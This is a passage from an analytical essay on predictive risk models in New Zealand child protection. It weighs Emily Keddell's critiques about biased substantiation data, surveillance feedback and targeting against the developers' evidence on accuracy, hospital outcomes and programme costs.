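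This is strong evidence that a family's income can affect a decision when the other facts are the same. It is less direct evidence about the New Zealand model, because the experiment measured recommendations to remove a child, not substantiation. Some workers may have assumed that a better-off family could pay for help at home. Other studies have had mixed results. Keddell (2019), in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, cites her own research with Ian Hyslop, in which New Zealand social workers saw Māori children as at greater risk than other children in the same situation. She also cites a Spanish study that found no ethnic or class bias among working caseworkers, though students judged physical abuse more severe when the family was poor.

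### The site-office result

The ministry's second model gave Keddell what looks like statistical proof of local inconsistency. The fourth strongest predictor of a finding was which Child, Youth and Family office served the child's address. Like the first model, this one dropped variables that added too little to the others. Keddell reasons that if the offices differed only because their areas had different levels of risk, the other variables would have accounted for the difference, so something about the offices themselves must affect the findings.

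The inference works only if the other variables measured local risk well, and they didn't. The office was the only variable for place. The researchers included it to stand for local deprivation, the density of alcohol outlets, social norms, the supply of services, and differences in how offices made decisions. They had no measure of support from the extended family, and knew about mental illness and addiction only where a parent had claimed a benefit because of them. Any need the other variables missed could easily show up as an effect of the office.

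Keddell's explanation has some support from abroad. She cites British research by Bywaters and colleagues, who found that children in poor neighbourhoods surrounded by wealthier ones had much more contact with child protection than children in equally poor neighbourhoods surrounded by deprived ones. In an American study she also cites, Font and Maguire-Jack found that workers were less likely to substantiate a report when the agency could help the family without a finding. Local practice probably explains part of the New Zealand result, but nobody has measured how much. If it does, a baby's score could rise because the family had moved to a town with a stricter office.

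### How past findings predict new ones

Three of the strongest predictors in the ministry's models were other children's contact with child protection services, a parent's own contact with those services in childhood, and time on a benefit. Keddell thinks the two kinds of contact predict new findings partly because the agency watches families it already knows.

Suppose the agency has removed a woman's first child. Its computer system alerts staff when she has another baby, and if they remove that baby at birth, they record a new finding. The two findings look like separate events in the data, so the formula gives earlier findings a heavy weight. Another family, with no record, may treat a baby just as badly without anyone noticing. The formula gives that baby a low score, and the records make the score look correct.

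Keddell gives two further reasons for the link. Many definitions of abuse take its persistence into account, so a past finding makes a new one easier to justify. A social worker who knows the history may also fear blame if something happens later. Her 2019 article also cites a study by Widom and colleagues of people with documented histories of childhood abuse or neglect. Others reported them to child protection services more often than similar people without such histories, but they did not report committing more physical or sexual abuse themselves.

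A past finding can still be a sign of danger, since some parents harm one child after another. But the records can't show whether a later finding reflects repeated harm or closer watching of the family.

Using the scores could make the problem worse. The ministry's researchers suggested that the formula could be updated every year. If high scores led to visits, and visits led to more notifications and findings, the next formula would rate the same kinds of family even higher. The researchers acknowledged this risk and called it a "ratchet" effect. Effective help would have the opposite effect, by preventing some findings. New Zealand never put the newborn scores into use, so nobody has seen a ratchet effect there.

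### Whether people would do better

The developers acknowledged the weakness of their data. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that social workers substantiate only a fraction of all maltreatment, and the ministry's researchers said this made it impossible to assess their model's true accuracy. Defenders of prediction rely more on comparing it with human judgement. Shlonsky, who reviewed the cancelled study, thought scores could reduce individual bias, and Vaithianathan and colleagues argued that a common threshold would leave less room for a clinician's preconceptions.

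Keddell concedes that in some studies professional judgement "performs no better than chance" at predicting future risk. Her 2019 article cites a trial at the New Zealand agency's intake centre in which social workers were right about future harm 60 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the tool. She also accepts that people rely on hidden rules of thumb and can be arbitrary or biased.

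Keddell answers that a formula may be "consistently biased". This seems right but incomplete. A score would stop two workers in the same office from treating identical records differently, but it would not remove a bias that many workers shared when they made those records. Shlonsky likewise warned that such a tool "perpetuates the current system". Whether a score is an improvement therefore depends on whether inconsistency between workers or shared bias is the larger problem, and the New Zealand evidence doesn't show which is.

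### Checking scores against hospital records

Staff in Allegheny County have used their version of the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. An independent evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as correct if a caseworker then opened a case. By that measure, accuracy rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent after staff began using the tool. It rose from 39 to 46 per cent for white children and stayed at 47 per cent for black children, so the racial gap narrowed. Keddell objects that the test is circular, because it uses one possibly biased decision to check another. The caseworkers did not see the score, but they knew the case had already been chosen for investigation.

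The developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), acknowledge "valid concerns" in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that such models may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying danger. The tool's first version predicted, among other things, whether someone would report a child again. They dropped this from the second version, partly because referral was the most racially disproportionate step in the process. The second version predicts only whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is still an official decision, and the Israeli experiment suggests that income can affect it.

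They therefore compared the scores with records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Social workers don't decide whether a child arrives there with an injury. The table gives odds ratios for visits after a report. A ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a visit were 1.73 times as high for children in the high-risk group as for other reported children. The team included cancer as a check, since a maltreatment score should not predict it.

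| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are evidence that the tool predicts more than officials' behaviour. The link is weaker for black children, so a high score was a less reliable sign of danger for them. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude from the cancer result that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only", but their figures don't quite support this. Among children who were not black, high scorers had clearly higher odds of a cancer visit, and the odds ratio was larger than the one for abuse injuries. This could be chance, since childhood cancer is rare, or the scores may partly reflect poor health or heavier use of the hospital.

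The Allegheny check also included only children whom somebody had already reported, so it can't test for visibility bias. A New Zealand study, *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, comes closer. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein trained a model on findings of abuse for children born in 2010 and scored all children born in 2011. Babies in the top tenth were 4.8 times as likely as other babies to die after the first month of life, and twice as likely to go to hospital. So findings of abuse are not too distorted for a model trained on them to identify children in danger. But poor children also die and fall ill more often for reasons other than abuse, so the result doesn't show that the model measured abuse correctly.

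Keddell cautiously supports predicting hospital admissions for injury directly. She writes that this might reduce the effects of surveillance, although misleading correlations would remain. But the ministry's researchers had already found that predicting these rare events was unworkable. The 3,000 highest scorers in their test model included 27 per cent of the children who had a finding of physical abuse or such an injury by age five, but fewer than 4 per cent of the 3,000 had either.

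### Undetected abuse among the false positives

If findings miss much abuse, some of the children counted as false positives were probably abused without anyone recording it. Of the children in the top 5 per cent of the ministry's scores, 57 per cent had at least one notification by age five, including roughly 830 of the 2,163 false positives in that group. The ministry's researchers also projected that the share with a finding would rise from 31 per cent at age five to about 40 per cent at age ten.

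Unsubstantiated reports don't prove abuse, but they strongly predict later findings of abuse and fatal injuries, according to American research cited in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*. Much abuse may also go unrecorded. Keddell notes that social workers had substantiated abuse for 10 per cent of a group of New Zealand children born in 1998. In a separate long-running study, 10 per cent of participants had definitely suffered abuse as children and another 27 per cent probably had.

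Keddell's complaint that the model is wrong about most of the families it flags treats recorded findings as the truth, but she also argues that substantiation doesn't reliably show whether abuse happened, so she can't press both points at full strength. The developers can't simply count unrecorded abuse as correct predictions, though. If Keddell is right about visibility, unrecorded abuse is more common in families whom officials seldom see, and those families mostly have low scores. The model would then miss even more abused children than its published sensitivity suggests.

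### Repairing the data

Much of what is new in Keddell's 2019 article concerns the drawbacks of the obvious remedy, which is to collect better data. Her example is a tool in Chicago that the authorities abandoned after it rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury, while missing others who did come to serious harm. One proposed fix was to stop deleting the records of unsubstantiated cases and train the formula on them. But some states delete those records to protect people from the effects of an unfounded accusation. Keddell argues that keeping them could also bring the racial and class biases in reporting into the data.

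She also has stronger evidence of uneven recording than she had in 2016. Swahn and colleagues asked young people in American detention whether they had been abused, and compared their answers with court records. Among white youths, 86 per cent said they had been abused and 12 per cent had a court record of it. For African Americans, the figures were 83 and 19 per cent. The two groups reported abuse at nearly the same rate, but African Americans were much more likely to have a court record of it. Young people in detention are an unusual group, so the gap may not be the same size among children in general.

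*Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare* (Keddell, 2026), an encyclopedia entry published in June, keeps the core of the argument. Keddell writes that risk scores are not "necessarily more accurate than humans", because the data do not reflect how common abuse is and feedback can distort the predictions. She thinks any remedy can only be partial, and suggests involving the people affected in designing a tool and using it with a family's consent. Consent would partly answer her privacy objection, but the family's score would still be based on the same records.

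## Changing families or changing their conditions

Keddell's 2014 article makes a political objection that would apply even if a model trained on perfect records could identify every child whom a parent would go on to abuse. Keddell argues that a government with a list of these children would treat abuse as a fault in their parents and neglect the conditions that make it more likely.

Keddell contrasts two ways of organising services for children. In a "child protection" orientation, officials look for dangerous parents, investigate them and step in once the risk passes a threshold. In a "child welfare" one, the state treats abuse as one result of strain on families and offers broad support, mostly to parents who will never harm a child. Real systems mix the two, and she feared that scoring families for risk would push New Zealand's system further towards investigation.

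Keddell uses "neo-liberal" to mean a politics that limits social protection and holds individuals responsible for their own troubles. In her 2015 post for Reimagining Social Work, she also calls the approach "residualist", because the state saves its help for the few people it expects to become abusive. She contrasts this with the "social democratic ideals of earlier times", when the state saw widespread economic protection as part of its purpose.

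### From a score to a policy

Keddell argues that a risk score presents a child's parents, chiefly the mother, as the source of danger. Poverty is then treated as, at most, a sign of a risky parent rather than a cause of abuse, and the state's task is reduced to finding and treating a few such parents. She thought this outcome likely because the government was cutting benefits and imposing sanctions on recipients.

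According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, nearly 45 per cent of the model's candidate variables described the child's main caregiver, 37 per cent described that person's partner and the other 18 per cent described the child, so none described the neighbourhood or the services available there.

The first model partly left out poverty for a statistical reason. Every family in it was on a benefit, and a hardship that all the families share can't help to rank them, however much harm it does. Time spent on a benefit could still affect the score. But the formula could not show how much abuse poverty causes, and a minister might easily read a list of predictors as a list of causes.

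The later steps are predictions about the government. The formula would allow a ministry to respond to a high score with a better house or a larger benefit. One reader of Keddell's post imagined this and raised a different concern, that equally needy families who just missed the cut-off would get nothing, and that they or their doctors might be tempted to adjust the facts that raise a score.

Keddell had good grounds for her prediction. The Child Poverty Action Group (2013) complained that the White Paper had failed to reflect the many submissions on poverty's role in maltreatment. Nazari, Oleson and De Haan analysed eight policy documents in *Problematizing Child Maltreatment* (2024) and found that New Zealand's policies had presented the problem mainly in terms of the child and risk. De Haan had been on Vaithianathan's 2012 team. Research Professional News' *Child safety review ignored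 stress of poverty* (2017) reports that Keddell made the same complaint about the government's later "social investment approach", which aimed to cut future spending on benefits, criminal justice and child protection.

The government had narrowed its aims before anyone used a model. The model may have suited a policy that ministers already preferred, in which case stopping the model would not have changed the policy much.

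### The comparison with breast screening

Vaithianathan and colleagues likened their model's accuracy to that of mammography and argued that the government was inconsistent in screening women for breast cancer while making no attempt to screen children for maltreatment. Findings of maltreatment among children under five were more than 20 times as common as breast cancer among the women offered screening.

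The comparison of predictive strength is fair, and the higher rate of findings improves the model's hit rate. The factor of 20 is less solid because it compares a figure that builds up over several years with a prevalence, which normally refers to one point in time. In their 2012 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues set the 5.4 per cent of children who have a finding by age five against a breast cancer prevalence of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

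Keddell accepted in 2015 that a statistician comparing one model with another might be satisfied, and that the tool "may well identify" people who need more help with parenting. But she rejects the "hidden gene" picture of abuse as a latent disease. A mammogram looks for a tumour that already exists, and a biopsy can show whether the scan was right. When a baby is born, there is no abuse to detect, and whether it happens will depend partly on what the family goes through next and what help it gets.

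This is a strong objection to the analogy but a weaker one to prediction. Doctors also estimate the risk of events that have not happened. Vaithianathan's team borrowed part of its method from a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. Whether patients return also depends on their circumstances at home. The delay before any abuse also makes prevention possible. Of the children who had a finding after first scoring in the top two deciles, only about a fifth had it within a year, and the median gap was about two and a half years.

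### The case for targeting

The developers' cost example is the best argument for choosing families by risk. It depends on a short formula:

cost per finding avoided = cost per child ÷ (share of children who would otherwise have a finding × share of those findings that the programme prevents)

The example uses the Nurse Family Partnership's home visits. In a trial, 29 per cent of families in the programme had substantiated maltreatment, compared with 54 per cent of the comparison group, a reduction of 46 per cent. For New Zealand, the developers assumed a one-hour visit every week for two years, costing NZ$8,210 per child. Their 2013 article instead uses an English cost of £6,000 per family.

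| Who is offered the programme | Share who would otherwise have a finding | Cost per finding avoided, 2012 report | Cost per finding avoided, 2013 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top decile | 48% | NZ$32,000 | £26,000 |
| Top two deciles | 37% | NZ$48,000 | not given |
| Every child on a benefit | 13% | not given | £99,000 |

The NZ$32,000 figure contains a slip. Vaithianathan and colleagues assume that half the families in the top decile accept, which gives 712 children, of whom 341 would otherwise have a finding. A 46 per cent reduction would prevent 157 findings and leave 184, but their report swaps the two numbers. The corrected cost is about NZ$37,000, still well below the cost for the top two deciles.

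Suppose the ministry could fund only those 712 places. Giving them to children in the top decile would prevent about 157 findings, compared with just over 40 if they went to children on a benefit chosen at random. The ministry would have to choose somehow, and refusing to use risk scores could leave more than 100 children with a finding that the programme might have prevented. The developers also cite research that the programme benefits society five times as much overall when it serves higher-risk mothers.

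They call the example a "back of the envelope" calculation and say it is not a serious business case. The NZ$8,210 is a nurse's salary of NZ$75,000 divided among the visits a nurse could make in a year, and it excludes the costs of travel, supervision and offices.

Keddell doubted that the 46 per cent reduction would carry over to the families the model identified, and several facts support that doubt. The programme serves first-time mothers, whereas a high score often reflected what had happened to a mother's older children. Its visits begin during pregnancy, but only 17 per cent of the New Zealand children had a benefit spell that began before birth. The reduction was also measured 15 years after the trial, while the model predicts findings by age five. If the programme prevented only 10 per cent of findings, it would have to enrol 21 families in the top decile to prevent one, at a cost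 of about NZ$170,000.

But a weaker programme would still prevent the most findings for the money in the top decile, if it prevented the same share of findings at every level of risk. Keddell's doubt is therefore a reason to spend the money on something else, or to first find out what works for the families with the highest scores, but not to give the same programme to all families.

### Services for everyone

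In 2015 Keddell called it "the wrong question" to ask which families will become abusive. She would rather spend the money on reducing the risk factors. She wanted less poverty, better drug treatment, and more support for people who had grown up in state care. She also wanted community services in poor areas where families move often, and parenting help attached to services that every family uses, so that a parent could get extra help without anyone first labelling her a risk.

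Her strongest point against targeting is that it would miss most of the abuse. In a footnote to the 2015 post, she notes that 56 per cent of the substantiated abuse in the developers' sample fell outside the top two deciles, or 63 per cent when children who were never on a benefit are included. In the developers' example, serving the top two deciles would avoid 280 findings a year, about 8 per cent of the national total. That would be well worth NZ$13.5 million, but it would leave most abuse for other policies to prevent.

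The cost formula also leaves out a service's other benefits. Keddell calls her proposals "public goods in their own right", because parents and children gain from a higher income or treatment for addiction even if no abuse would have occurred. Dividing a housing programme's whole cost by the number of abuse findings it prevented would therefore be a poor way to judge the programme.

Keddell gives no estimate in her 2015 and 2016 articles of how much abuse her proposals would prevent. She relies heavily on the link between poverty and abuse, which doesn't by itself show that extra money would protect children. Oranga Tamariki's *Welfare and tax settings research brief* draws on experimental studies of policy because they can help separate the effect of income from that of other differences between families. A defender of prediction could also argue that reducing poverty takes lasting political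 agreement, and that babies born in the meantime still need protection.

A government could use risk scores to target families and also provide broader support, so Keddell's case against targeting is strongest if scoring would replace that support. Whether it would depends more on New Zealand politics than on the model.

### The uses she accepted

In the 2014 article, Keddell accepted three uses of the model. The government could use it to plan services for whole populations, score individual families who had consented, and design specialist services for people with particular combinations of problems. All three fit a child welfare orientation because they would use the data to decide what help to provide, without singling out parents who had not consented.

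Keddell's 2015 post is mostly about rights, data and the case for broader services, and in it she does not endorse any use of the model. By 2016 her main concern was the unreliability of recorded findings. She wrote that this limited the model's value for identifying individuals, whether to offer them preventive help or to guide decisions about a report.

In 2016 Keddell favoured using the data for planning by area. The Treasury was already using it to find communities with high need and several risk factors. She also suggested intensive services for the families with the highest scores, whom the agency probably knew already. If so, she argued, the problem was how to respond to them, rather than how to find them. The ministry's own working group had advised waiting until there was "capacity to respond appropriately to the children referred".

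In *Peer And Statistical Review Of The Report*, Fluke and Wulczyn (2013), two American reviewers of the ministry's study, also recommended directing preventive resources to areas with more children at risk. They found it "unclear and troubling" whether the ministry had services that would reduce the risk. They warned that if a service did not work, officials might treat the family as having failed and use that as grounds for removing the child.

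Keddell quotes these two points as one passage, but they come from separate recommendations. Fluke and Wulczyn raised the second as a reason to test the services together with the model, and took no position on whether a trial should go ahead. Another reviewer, Schwartz (2013), was more favourable to scoring individuals. In *Final External Peer Review*, Schwartz thought the model was too inaccurate to trigger coercive action but might help with decisions about prevention.

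Planning by area would not remove the problem with the records. If one office substantiates reports more readily than another, its area will look needier. Adding together many families' scores cancels out random errors but not this bias. Mistakes would do less harm, though, because they would send extra services to the wrong suburb without accusing any particular parent.

### Ranking reports instead of newborns

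Dylan Mordaunt made a new case for prediction in March 2026, in The Conversation article *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* He considers what social workers, who are under more strain than ever, could gain from using such tools more actively, and what the dangers might be. Strain on staff is a better argument for ranking the reports they already receive than for scoring newborns, because scoring newborns would send them more families.

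New Zealand had already tested scores at intake, in the project that continued after the minister's 2014 decision. The official summary, *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers*, concludes that a "Background Risk Indicator" could improve decisions and calls the results a clear platform for moving towards implementation.

Several of Keddell's objections are weaker here. As in Allegheny County, the agency must decide about a reported family with or without a score. The breast-screening analogy no longer applies, since ranking reports is closer to deciding which patients with symptoms a doctor should see first. In a later guest post, *Risk prediction tools in child welfare contexts*, Keddell notes that intake workers may already have legal access to the information. She also accepts that they work with vague reports, little time and little chance to learn how their decisions turned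 out.

Keddell still objects that an official should judge people on what they have done, not on how closely they resemble others. The objection applies to any score, though an experienced worker who relies on past cases does something similar less openly. Her statistical comparison in the post is less convincing. She concludes that intake workers were far more accurate than the newborn model because their accuracy was 60 per cent and the model's hit rate was about 25 per cent. But a hit rate can't be compared with overall accuracy.

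Her objection to the data fully applies. Aroturuki Tamariki, the body that monitors the child protection system, states in *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) that Māori are 27 per cent of young people but the subject of 57 per cent of reports. A quarter of young Māori reported in the past year had ten or more earlier reports. If each report raised a child's score, any bias in who gets reported would directly affect the ranking.

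A child may also be reported ten times because nobody helped after the first nine. Aroturuki Tamariki attributes the repeated reports to unmet need, and found that Māori children waited longer for a response even when staff had classed the report as critical or very urgent. A better ranking would not have fixed those delays, because staff already knew the cases were urgent. This supports Keddell's 2016 argument that the main shortage is of help. A score might be more useful for a report that looks minor but concerns a child with a worrying history.

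Ranking reports also does not help children whom nobody has reported. According to Aroturuki Tamariki's *Towards a stronger safety net to prevent abuse of children* (2025), carers kill babies under one more often than they kill older children, and these babies are rarely seen.
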